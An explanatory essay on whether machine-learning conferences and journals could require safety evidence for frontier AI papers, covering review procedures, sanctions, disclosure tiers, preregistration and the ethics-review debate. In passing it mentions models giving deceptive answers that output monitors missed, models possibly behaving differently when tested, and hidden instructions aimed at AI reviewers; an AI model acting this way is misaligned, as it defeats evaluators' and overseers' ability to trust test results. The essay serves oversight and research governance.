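# Could journals and conferences enforce safety preconditions on frontier AI research?

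## What journals and conferences control, and when

A publication venue is a journal or conference that reviews papers and decides which ones to publish. Most sciences rely on journals, but machine learning, the field behind current AI systems, relies mainly on annual conferences. The three most influential are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers cite papers accepted at these conferences when they apply for jobs and promotions, so they pay attention to the organisers' rules.

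Since 2005, the journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) have refused to publish clinical trials that were not publicly registered before the first patient enrolled. An AI venue could attempt something similar by setting a safety precondition, which means accepting papers on frontier AI only if they include specified evidence or disclosures about safety. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and research on building or testing them. How much a precondition could achieve depends on what the venue controls and how early it can intervene.

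### How a paper gets accepted

NeurIPS 2026 followed the usual submission process, with full papers due on 6 May. Authors uploaded an anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text, followed by references, any appendices and a compulsory checklist covering topics such as reproducibility, research ethics and social impact. Organisers can reject a paper without full review (desk rejection). NeurIPS (2026) lists mostly clerical grounds for this in its handbook: reduced margins, too many pages, a link that reveals the authors' names, or the same work under review elsewhere.

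The remaining papers go to reviewers, who are researchers in the field and often have their own papers in the same round. They rate each paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair finds the reviewers for a batch of papers, leads their discussion and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and a few program chairs are responsible for the whole process. Reviewers are not told who wrote a paper, and NeurIPS forbids them from finding out. They are therefore not supposed to know when a paper comes from a company with a frontier model, although the submission system records the authors' names.

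In a newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) gave authors from 27 July to 3 August to answer their reviews. They could report new results but could not upload a revised paper, and the original submission remained the basis for the decision. Eight days may be enough to rerun a small experiment but is probably too short to commission new tests for weapons or hacking skills, so authors would need to have most safety evidence in hand by May. Decisions came out on 24 September. After acceptance, authors must add a statement of funding and competing interests to the final, "camera-ready" version.

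NeurIPS reviewers and area chairs can flag a paper for separate ethics review if they suspect it breaches the conference's code of ethics, and the review form includes a box for major concerns about "Safety and security". The ethics reviewers only comment on the paper, but the program chairs can reject it "in extreme cases", regardless of its scientific merit. ICML also has reviewers flag papers by category. Under ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks that come directly from their methods or data, but they need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. That exemption could cover many of the concerns people have about frontier AI.

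Journals don't need to review all their papers on one schedule. NeurIPS (2026) describes journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) as accepting papers on a rolling schedule. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) contrasts TMLR, where each paper has its own review deadlines, with ICLR, where all papers share one. A journal editor who finds safety evidence missing can also send the paper back for months of further work and then reconsider it, while a conference has to answer thousands of authors on the same day.

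ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions and 6,552 acceptances for its 2026 conference. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), which describes an experiment run at that conference, reports 76,159 authors and an acceptance rate of 26.6%. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). NeurIPS's own *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives totals of 21,575 for 2025 and 9,467 for 2020. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* estimates that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours of expert time, at two hours a review.

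ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions, but according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), withdrawals and desk rejections left only 13,763 to be accepted or rejected. A venue with a rule for frontier research would first have to pick out the papers on frontier models from all its submissions. The labels that NeurIPS authors choose from (general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, negative results) would not help.

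### What a venue can do to an author

Desk rejection takes organisers less work than any other sanction, since they can apply it without a full set of reviews, and they can extend it well beyond one paper. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik et al.) warns that collusion, hidden instructions to AI reviewers or batches of near-identical papers may lead organisers to desk-reject every submission by every author of the offending paper, including authors who knew nothing about it. The director of a large research group who is named on twenty submissions could lose all of them because of a violation in one.

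Conditional acceptance is a milder option, and NeurIPS already has something close to it for dual-use research, which people could use for harm as well as good. If a paper doesn't discuss the dual-use implications of its method, the area chair may ask the authors to fix this in the final version, or may reject the paper and encourage them to try another conference. This is about as close as current rules come to a safety precondition, but it covers only discussion, and the area chair decides whether to insist on it.

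A venue can also attach visible labels to papers. Conferences already sort accepted papers into talks and posters, and NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Organisers could mark papers as "safety evidence supplied" or "none supplied" with few changes to their existing process.

After acceptance, journals and conferences can retract a paper and exclude its authors. NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate breaches of its code of ethics even after publication. It can revoke a paper's published status, sanction its authors at future conferences, pass their names to sister conferences and inform their home institutions. Informing the institution can matter to a university researcher, but it probably matters less to staff at a frontier company, because the company may well have made the decision that breached the code.

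Venues have been adding to these rules for years, mostly to cope with the volume of submissions. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* traced ICLR's policies over a decade and found that the number of mechanisms for managing review rose from 5 to 39. The newer ones tended to control admission or punish abuse.

Exclusion also has a political limit, because organisers depend on researchers for papers and reviews and cannot easily keep a rule that much of the research community rejects. When preparing its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS linked to a US government sanctions tool that covered far more restrictions than the conference was legally required to apply. Researchers objected, and the organisers apologised and replaced the link, as they explain on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page.

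Journals and conferences cannot inspect a company's data centre, subpoena its test logs or fine anyone. When they investigate, they can question the authors and draw conclusions from the answers. They have no say over whether a company trains a model or whom it sells the model to, and the company still has the model if they reject or retract its paper.

### Where a venue enters the life of a model

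A company usually tests a frontier model while training it, then has staff use it internally before releasing it to customers. The release usually comes with a system card, the developer's own report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Researchers may then post a paper about the model as a preprint, on a public server such as arXiv, before peer review or without any. They submit some of those papers to a conference or journal, which has no say until then. Acceptance comes months later. At NeurIPS 2026, a paper submitted on the deadline waited 20 weeks for a decision and seven months for the conference to open.

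A venue's decision could come before a model's release if a laboratory submits a paper on a training method before building the large model that will use it. But when a paper introduces or tests an existing frontier model, most of the decisions that matter for safety have already been made by the time a reviewer reads it.

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government's catalogue of company safety practices, warns that merely developing a high-risk system may lead to harm if the model leaks, is stolen or causes damage in internal use. The catalogue therefore places risk assessments before both development and deployment. A conference has no contact with the authors at either point. It also doesn't control when the public first reads the work. NeurIPS, for example, accepts papers that are already online as preprints.

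A venue can influence these earlier stages only by announcing in advance that it will refuse papers whose authors skipped some step, as the ICMJE journals do with trial registration. This works only on developers who expect, when they train or test the model, to want to publish in that venue later.

### Three possible preconditions

In a preregistered evaluation, the developer files a dated record of the test's methods, thresholds and planned analysis before running it. For example, a company might record in March that it will ask its next model 300 virology questions and treat any score above the average for trained virologists as a warning. Its paper would then report the result against that threshold. The UK government similarly recommended that companies define their internal thresholds as specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree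 on whether a model had crossed them. It also doubted that any fixed set of tests could yet detect all identified risks reliably enough.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. A developer might argue that a coding assistant is safe to sell to vetted firms because it failed at realistic hacking tasks in tests, and filters and account checks would stop most misuse if the tests missed something.

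A disclosure rule requires authors to report specified facts, whatever those facts show. A venue might require every paper on a new frontier model to list the dangerous-capability evaluations the developer ran and their results, or to state that the developer ran none. These evaluations test whether a model can give serious help with harm, such as weapons development or cyberattacks. NeurIPS once asked authors for impact statements, which were a loose version of this kind of rule.

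Authors break a disclosure rule only by leaving something out or lying. With preregistration, an organiser compares the dated plan with the published result, and a paper with an alarming result can still pass. A safety case can fail because its argument is weak, so someone has to judge the argument.

It also matters whether a venue's condition applies to the claims in a paper or to the research and the model behind them. A condition on claims requires authors to support what they write, so they need evidence that a model is safe only if they say it is. A condition on the research requires them to have done something, or refrained from something, whatever the paper contains.

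Venues already impose conditions on both a paper's claims and the work behind them. As a condition on claims, NeurIPS expects enough information for others to reproduce the results. As conditions on the work, it requires researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage and to follow their institution's procedures for studies on people, and it refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal.

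A condition on the model is hard to meet when the authors do not own it. University researchers who test a commercial model over the internet could preregister their test, but they could hardly write a safety case for a system whose training and safeguards they have never seen. A company, by contrast, could develop a training method on a small, harmless model, meet every condition on the resulting paper, and then apply the method to its largest system.

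### What enforcement would take

A venue can enforce a rule only if someone can check compliance, the sanction sets the author back, and the author has no easy alternative. The NeurIPS page limit does well on all three. Anyone can check whether a paper exceeds the nine-page limit, a desk rejection delays publication by months, and an author who moves to another big conference will probably find a page limit there too. Rules on human subjects are harder to check directly, so venues rely on authors' institutions to examine the research. ICML, for example, asks for evidence that authors followed their institution's approval procedure or qualified for an exemption.

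Safety preconditions would be harder to enforce. A full safety case would not fit into nine pages, so much of it would sit in appendices or supplementary files, and NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read supplementary material. How much a rejection hurts a company depends on how badly it wants the acceptance. Authors can also submit to another conference or post a preprint, if they have not already done so. Any one of these three weaknesses can defeat the rule. Strict checks and heavy penalties achieve little if authors can put the same paper online that afternoon and lose nothing by it.

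There are three main views on whether venues should enforce safety preconditions. The first is that they should reject frontier papers that lack safety evidence, because acceptance is what they can withhold. The second is that they should have authors report risks and tests but should not reject papers on safety grounds. The third is that enforcement is a job for governments, which can inspect and punish, and can do so before a model is in use.

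## The case for making safety evidence a condition of acceptance

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), by four computer scientists at the University of Oxford, sets out a detailed plan for a binding rule that would let authors draw strong safety conclusions only from evidence that someone independent can examine. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI researchers disclose less evidence for the claims that matter more, which they call an "evidential inversion". When someone reports a better score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, other researchers can usually get the code, the model and the test images and rerun the experiment. When a company reports that outside experts found no worrying risk of its model helping to build a biological weapon, readers usually get a paragraph of prose, with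 no test protocol and no explanation of what would have counted as worrying. The weapons result matters much more, because companies use such findings to justify releasing models and governments draw on them when they write rules.

Two studies offer some support for this complaint. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, tried to verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers, using the material released with each claim. Only 21% passed, mainly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete test protocols and lack of access to the test conditions. Company documents are not conference papers, but Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found a similar weakness in research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. None of the ten alignment papers reviewed cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external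 attempt to break its central result. Navaie read all ten alone, and with so few papers, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the problem as one of measurement, which conferences already handle as part of their normal work. They cite work by Chouldechova and colleagues on attack success rates, the share of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards that succeed. Researchers compare these rates between models, but the rates often differ because teams measured them differently. Reviewers can't detect this without the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact model version. If they accept the paper anyway, NeurIPS publishes a conclusion that its reviewers couldn't check, and regulators may then rely on it. On this view, requiring the evidence holds safety results to the same standard as any other result, and companies can still release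 whatever models they like.

### Which papers the rule would cover

The rule would apply to any "frontier AI safety claim", meaning an assertion that a highly capable general-purpose model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. The assertion would count only if governments, standards bodies or buyers are likely to use it, whether or not the authors intended them to.

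A model counts as frontier if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, or more than 10^26, the figure in California's SB-53. Either is enough, so the lower threshold applies. A smaller model also counts if the paper presents evidence that it can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carry out cyberattacks on its own, replicate itself or deceive people strategically. Authors could avoid the second criterion by describing their results cautiously, so Vishwarupe and colleagues add a cruder test that reviewers can apply by reading the paper. A paper is in scope if it reports any evaluation of those four abilities, whatever the result.

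The rule covers a general benchmark score only if the authors use it in their abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue that the model should be released or that a safeguard works well enough.

The definition and the cruder test can produce different results. Suppose a university group measures how well an open model hacks into practice servers, publishes the score and draws no conclusion about safety. The evaluation brings the paper into scope. But on the proposed checklist, the group would only have to say whether its paper makes a frontier safety claim, and it could honestly answer no. NeurIPS would have to decide which test takes priority before it could penalise anyone for a wrong answer.

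### What authors would have to supply

Researchers submitting a paper in scope would attach a claim inventory. For each safety claim, it would list the evidence needed to evaluate the claim, how much of that evidence the researchers will disclose, and any uncertainty from limited access or later changes to the model.

Each claim also needs a scope statement that records which version of the model the authors tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, which parts of the surrounding system were running, and what remains uncertain. These details matter because a company may test an early version and release a later one, or loosen a model's refusals during testing to see the worst it could do. If the scope statement is missing or vague, readers should treat the claim as limited, however much other evidence the authors release.

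The proposal then sorts claims into three tiers of disclosure. Public disclosure is the default.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors supply | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk of misuse or to security, privacy or legal position | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, and model version, so that others can rerun the test | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
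| Controlled | Publication would be risky but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for the redactions | Strong conclusions with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and of why nobody outside can see the evidence | Background only |

Authors can keep a restricted claim in the paper, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold, that its safeguards are adequate or that its release is justified. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling" the claim. The scheme most clearly becomes a condition of acceptance when a paper's main empirical result depends on restricted evidence, because that paper would be unsuitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper.

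In the first year, the whole scheme would consist of five new questions on the checklist that NeurIPS authors already have to complete. Authors would first say whether their paper makes a frontier safety claim, and those who answer no could stop there. The rest would say which tier applies to each claim and why, whether they have supplied the prompts, scoring rules and model version under that tier, what each claim covers, and whether every numerical safety claim comes with a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the first question to take minutes and a full inventory to take several hours.

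### A paper with claims in all three tiers

To show how this would work, they invented a paper arguing that a particular kind of refusal training brings a model called Frontier-7B below a critical threshold for help with CBRN weapons. If the name means seven billion parameters, its training would probably use far fewer than 10^25 operations. The paper would then be in scope only because it reports a CBRN evaluation.

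The paper's central claim is that the model does not exceed a "medium uplift" threshold on 2,400 internal test prompts. Publishing the prompts could help someone build a weapon, so the authors request controlled review. They give the panel the prompts, the instructions for the AI models that scored the answers, the reasoning behind the threshold, the score for each prompt and access to the tested version. The panel finds the claim adequately supported and publishes three caveats. The AI scores differed from the majority human judgement on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, the testers did not run the model as an agent with tools, and nobody checked whether it behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. The authors may therefore conclude that this version stayed below the threshold on these prompts, offline and without tools, but not that an agent built on the same model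 would.

A more modest claim is that the training raised the refusal rate on a public set of harmful prompts from 71% to 94%. Anyone can rerun this test, so the claim goes in the public tier with full support, including a confidence interval of 19.4 to 26.7 percentage points for the improvement. The result shows how often the model refuses those prompts, which is not enough to establish whether the model is safe to release.

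The authors also report that 90 days of monitoring the model in use suggested that incidents did not escalate. They cannot show the monitoring data even to a confidential panel, so they may mention this finding as background but cannot use it to justify the release.

The example contains mistakes that a careful panel should catch. It describes the rise in refusals as a reduction, and its scope statement gives the judge's error rate as "not estimated", although the panel quotes a rate of about 8%. If that rate held for all 2,400 prompts, the AI judge and the humans would disagree on about 190 of them. Nobody in the example works out whether those disagreements could push the model over the threshold.

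A deeper problem is that the title credits refusal training with lowering the risk, but the testers had loosened the model's refusals before running the weapons test. A low score under those conditions is evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but little evidence of whether the training works. The fictional panel passes the claim without mentioning this. Even with all the evidence, reviewers still have to judge whether the test supports the conclusion, because a checklist won't do that for them.

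### Panel, labels and penalties

The confidential panel would start as a pilot in the second year and take at most five papers per cycle. Its five to seven members would serve three-year terms and come from universities, government AI safety institutes and, under some conditions, independent testing organisations. They would have to withdraw from any case involving a co-author from the past five years. A partner institution would hold the sensitive material, much as medical ethics boards handle patient data. A single expert could sign off on less hazardous material, such as a proprietary test with no weapons or hacking content.

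Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 200 to 300 hours of panel work for five papers. That is less than 0.2% of the 184,000 hours that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took by one estimate, but each paper would need 40 to 60 hours, shared among the panel.

In the third year, accepted papers would carry one of three labels, "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim", and penalties would begin. If authors justified their tier poorly, the organisers would ask for a revision. If they refused to move to the tier the panel recommended, the area chair would treat the claim as weaker when summarising the reviews, and the paper would get the "Restricted Claim" label. Desk rejection would be reserved for authors who requested confidential review in bad faith.

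The proposal is milder than its title suggests, because until the third year a missing prompt set only counts against the paper in review, as a missing baseline would. The revision step fits poorly with the current schedule, since NeurIPS 2026 did not let authors upload a new version before the decision. Organisers would have to change the schedule or make acceptance conditional on corrections to the final version.

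Organisers have shown that they will enforce a harsher rule when they can detect violations. NeurIPS (2026) required papers in its position-paper track to be substantially human-written, ran 969 submissions through AI-detection software and desk-rejected 178 of them. For another 123, it let authors prove that they had complied, for example by supplying the paper's version history. A safety rule could put the burden of proof on authors in the same way. But NeurIPS chose cut-offs on a numerical score, and organisers have no comparable tool for judging whether a model was tested well enough for weapons risks.

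### Whether companies would still submit

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that leading laboratories send their most significant technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that company publications lack. They add that regulators treat reviewed findings differently from unreviewed ones. For these reasons, they see value in having safety results peer reviewed, even though companies can already publish them on their own websites or give them directly to governments.

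They give little evidence for either part of this reply. They say that three influential methods for training models to behave well appeared "at or around NeurIPS", but their reference list gives one of them, Constitutional AI, as a preprint. All three papers describe methods. A company's case that a specific product is safe to release is a different kind of document, and their main example of one is for Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The evidence on that model came from the company's technical report and risk assessment, and from evaluations by two outside institutes. None of these was a NeurIPS paper, so the rule would not have applied to them. DeepSeek did put its R1 model through peer review at *Nature*, which shows that a company will sometimes want this kind of approval, but one case isn't enough to tell how much it would give up to get it.

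On regulators, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Bommasani (2025). *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* does say that peer review gives some signal of which evidence is credible. But a footnote explains that the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the evidence endorsed by 30 countries, does not require its sources to be peer-reviewed. The report's writers choose sources by originality, impact and transparency. Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that the EU's AI Office uses reviewed research when developing standards, but the office could do so and still accept a company's own report.

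A related objection is that a stricter rule would drive companies away. The reply to this objection has better support, at least on whether companies could comply. Anthropic's policy, for example, commits it to publishing risk reports with minimal redactions and giving outside reviewers a fuller private version, so at least one frontier developer already accepts something like controlled review. That doesn't show it would accept a panel it hadn't chosen, on a conference's timetable, to publish a paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't survey companies or estimate how many papers NeurIPS might lose.

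They add that if a laboratory cannot show its evidence even in confidence, readers learn something about the claim. That is fair for a paper under review, but it doesn't help with one the company never submits, because outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was weak or the company didn't want the trouble.

Bommasani's paper supports the proposal only in part. It defends NeurIPS against the charge that policy is outside its remit, pointing out that the conference has widened that remit many times. But it wants NeurIPS to build agreement among researchers through a standing working group, a special track, debates and surveys, and it proposes no conditions on papers. One suggested topic is which evaluations deserve trust. A venue with a binding rule would need some agreement on that, or each panel would have to decide case by case.

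### What a rerun would miss

Suppose a company tries ten versions of a hacking test, finds that its model stays below the danger threshold in one of them, and publishes that one with all its prompts and code. Other researchers rerun it and get the same result. The paper would qualify for the public tier, and readers wouldn't know about the other nine versions. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask authors to disclose extensive information about the test they report, but not to register it in advance.

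Preregistration is meant to close this gap. In *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents*, an ICML 2026 position paper, Michelle Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are especially open to selective reporting because researchers can easily change the model, wording or settings and run them again. Vaccaro calls on conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard. The paper is about behavioural experiments, such as studies of how agents negotiate, but the argument applies at least as well to a dangerous-capability evaluation whose result could delay a product.

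Navaie would go further than Vishwarupe and colleagues. For claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures, and for claims used to justify deployment, Navaie suggests that venues could refuse papers that lack a full replication package, a report from people who tried to break the result, and a structured list of known uncertainties. The argument for making this compulsory is that a company that pays for hostile testing on its own loses time to rivals that skip it, whereas a venue's rule places the same requirement on everyone who wants to publish there. Navaie also proposes random audits of accepted papers and a lottery to decide which major claims an outside team must test, so that authors can't predict which results will be checked.

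The scheme has had little testing. Navaie scored eight well-known alignment papers against it and concluded that independent verification was near zero in every group, but in the accompanying table three of the four groups score 0.75 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 2. A second reader scored only three of the papers. Navaie accepts that the scheme remains a proposal until a venue, funder or laboratory tries it and compares the results with existing practice.

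Conferences can also improve the published record through less strict measures. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) proposes a prominent place for papers that challenge published work, and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces a trial track for replication studies in 2026. Both depend on someone volunteering to check a paper after it has appeared. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that demanding the evidence earlier would leave fewer claims to correct. *Reproducibility* (2025) makes a similar case, arguing that policymakers struggle to identify reliable findings when researchers publish quickly under weak standards.

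None of these checks can make a poor test informative. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that current methods offer useful but limited evidence, and that people routinely treat it as more conclusive than it is. Vishwarupe and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which models gave deceptive answers that none of the tested output monitors caught. A model that can do that once can probably do it again when someone else runs the same test. They propose that authors state this uncertainty openly, which should lead to narrower claims but won't reveal what the model can do.

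### Papers that make no safety claim

The proposal governs what authors say about safety. A paper that makes no safety claim and includes none of the listed evaluations is exempt, even if it describes a new frontier model or a training method that makes such models much more capable. It can still report general results, such as scores in mathematics and programming. The exemption applies even if the model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, because the compute threshold only determines which models a safety claim can be about.

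This gives authors an incentive to leave safety evaluations out of their papers. Suppose a company tests its new model for help with biological weapons, gets an alarming result, and then writes a paper only about the model's mathematics. It has nothing to declare. A competitor that runs the same test and reports it must complete the inventory, justify its tier and perhaps face the panel. Vishwarupe and colleagues counted any reported evaluation, whatever its result, to stop authors from playing down dangerous findings, but authors can still avoid the rule by not reporting the evaluation.

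A broader rule would require safety evidence in every paper that introduces or substantially improves a frontier model. A company with an alarming test result would then have to report it or conceal it and risk a misconduct finding. The rule would also put pressure on developers that run no such tests to start, provided they wanted to publish and knew about the rule early enough.

The broader rule would require much more reviewing time. If it covered one in a hundred of the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 and each needed 40 to 60 hours of specialist review, that would take roughly 12,000 to 18,000 hours, or 7% to 10% of the estimated reviewing time for the whole conference. Organisers could avoid most of this work by examining only papers they were about to accept. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 5,286 accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025, and one in a hundred of those would need about 2,100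 to 3,200 hours. That is still around ten times the hours needed for the proposed pilot, and reviewers would have to do the work in the last weeks before decisions.

A broader rule would also lose the proposal's most useful compromise. When authors can't show their evidence for a safety claim, reviewers can require them to weaken the claim and still accept the rest of the paper. A paper on a faster training method has no safety claim to weaken, so the organisers would have to accept it without the evidence or reject work that may be scientifically sound. Some authors could not comply, because they have no inside access to the model they are improving or have tried their method only on a small one.

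Venues could start smaller by requiring frontier papers to include a disclosure statement on dangerous-capability evaluations, and refusing only those that omit it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) suggests a comparable rule for papers that evaluate language models: journals could require authors to state the exact model version, the kind of capability they are claiming and, where relevant, whether the model's step-by-step reasoning was switched on. This would take about 500 characters. Authors often omit these details now. Among 524 papers on models capable of such reasoning, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. An organiser could quickly check for a missing safety statement, but a company that had done no testing could satisfy the rule by writing "none".

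## The case for asking authors to report risks without refusing papers

A second view is that venues should ask authors to consider the harm their work could do and report it in the paper, but should base acceptance on the science. A company that answers "none" when asked about its safety tests still gives readers some information, which is roughly what this view aims for. Most people who have argued for it were writing about AI ethics in general, including privacy, bias and misuse, rather than frontier models. Few of them ruled out rejection altogether.

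### From a blog post to conference rules

*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first published as a blog post in 2018, complained that computer scientists describe the benefits of their inventions and leave out the harms. It compared this to medical researchers writing up a treatment and ignoring its side effects. It proposed that peer reviewers insist that authors discuss "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", with evidence. As a first test of what was reasonable, it suggested that authors cover any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage.

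Hecht and colleagues would still publish a paper that seemed likely to do more harm than good. They wanted peers to hold a researcher's choice of projects against them in hiring and promotion instead. But they would reject a paper that misdescribed its effects, a condition that applies to what authors claim and not to what they build. In one of their examples, reviewers reject a paper on predicting illness from people's social media posts because the researchers praise the benefits of early diagnosis but don't mention privacy.

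In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, but organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of that statement. In their 2021 assessment of the requirement, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues thought that researchers could spot some risks before anyone else because they know the technical limits of their own work. This would give policymakers more time to respond. Comparing statements could also show where researchers agreed or disagreed about a risk.

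But Prunkl and colleagues also warned that researchers might write poor statements, come to resent the subject, or believe that a paragraph had dealt with it. Readers might feel safer than they should. They considered success "by no means guaranteed", and their list of ways to make authors take the task seriously included letting reviewers reject papers with unsatisfactory statements.

For 2021, NeurIPS made the statement optional and added a checklist and ethics guidelines. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) reports that the NeurIPS chairs said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. NeurIPS (2021) cited Prunkl and colleagues among those who had asked for more structure, and said the guidelines should help authors reflect before submitting.

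The best-known summary of this approach comes from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, in which the organisers, Bengio, Raji and colleagues, wrote that ethics reviews "are meant to be educational, not prohibitive". Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) quote only the last three words in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, but the original sentence begins "At this early stage of adoption", so the organisers were describing a starting point and left room for something stricter.

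They did use the process to teach authors. They sent flagged papers to ethics reviewers even when the papers were unlikely to be accepted on technical grounds, so that authors could use the advice in their next version. But they also made eight acceptances conditional on changes, and they rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

A year later, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues wrote in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022) that they had not designed the reviews to punish or exclude anyone, and that the conference should establish norms rather than penalise researchers who do important technical work. They also reported that people were unsure whether an ethical problem alone could get a technically sound paper rejected.

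ICML's 2026 rules follow the same approach. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify direct risks, discuss them thoughtfully and explain their decisions. ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways of reducing the risks "whenever feasible". Even a paper with a direct connection to weapons needs only a thoughtful discussion, to which its authors "may" add recommendations. The guidelines set no penalty for a thin discussion. Their categories for flagging papers include bias, privacy and legal compliance but not dangerous capabilities, so a reviewer worried that a model could help with bioweapons would probably have to flag the paper under inappropriate applications.

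### Whether reviewers should act as regulators

In December 2020, Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, objected on Twitter to NeurIPS rejecting papers after ethics reviews. As GeekWire reported, he asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias, and since when conferences were in the business of "policing the perceived ethics of technical papers". Rumman Chowdhury, formerly head of responsible AI at Accenture, replied that Domingos was dismissing rigorous methods of ethical assessment that he didn't know.

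A calmer version of the objection concerns procedure. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, pointed out that outsiders couldn't see what criteria NeurIPS had used to reject four papers on ethical grounds in 2020. Its author accepted that there could be legitimate reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics, but saw "a fine line" between those and disliking a paper's result or research question. People can usually read a regulator's rules and appeal its decisions, whereas a NeurIPS author has a week to answer reviewers who may never have assessed this kind of risk before.

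Reviewers also disagree with one another. Prunkl and colleagues point out that decisions by institutional review boards (IRBs), the committees that approve research on people, vary widely between institutions, even though IRBs consider a much narrower question than how a technology will affect society. At NeurIPS 2021, pairs of ethics reviewers often disagreed about whether a paper had a problem at all.

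These are good reasons not to have reviewers decide whether a line of research should exist, but weaker reasons never to refuse a paper, because a venue can enforce a more modest requirement. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) quote the rules of USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, under which failing to consider and address potential harms may lead to rejection whatever the paper's scientific value. Cranor and colleagues recommend that a separate, more multidisciplinary ethics committee review flagged papers, which would relieve ordinary reviewers of some of the work.

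Security researchers seem to want ethics rules both to educate and to block unethical papers. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, asked 20 of them about the purpose of such rules, and the answers included raising awareness and preventing the publication of unethical work. Education can raise awareness, but a committee can hardly keep unethical work out if it has promised never to refuse a paper on ethical grounds.

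### Effects that are hard to foresee

A method for training neural networks more efficiently could be used in a hearing aid or a missile. Prunkl and colleagues note that forecasting such uses is difficult even for social scientists who specialise in it, and most computer scientists have no training in it. They say that asking computer scientists to report risks is like asking ethicists to add a statement on whether anyone could compute their idea of fairness.

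They also describe an experiment by Owen and Goldberg, in which nanoscience researchers had to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects when applying for a grant. None addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some later said they had felt out of their depth.

Hecht and colleagues answer that computer scientists already predict the effects of their work when they promise that it will benefit the world and seek funding on that basis, so they can try to predict harms too. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) extends this to pure theory and argues that such work can rest on unstated social claims, which authors should make explicit. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) considers impact statements particularly helpful for papers about methods, whose authors might otherwise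 overlook the effects of their work.

For many frontier papers, though, a venue can ask about the past instead of asking for a forecast. It can ask whether a company tested its model for help with cyberattacks, and what the company found. The objection is stronger for a university group that has tried a new training method on a small model and can't know which company will use it, or for what. A venue could reasonably ask that group for a few sentences of reflection, but it would be odd to reject its paper for guessing wrong.

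### Who would bear the cost

A binding rule is hardest on researchers with the fewest people to help them comply. A frontier company has safety staff and lawyers, while a doctoral student may have a laptop and some credit for a commercial model. Luccioni and colleagues decided not to require IRB approval because of this sort of inequality, since access to such boards varies greatly between countries. Prunkl and colleagues add that authors facing a deadline will put the paper before the statement, and that disputes over these rules could divide researchers according to their resources.

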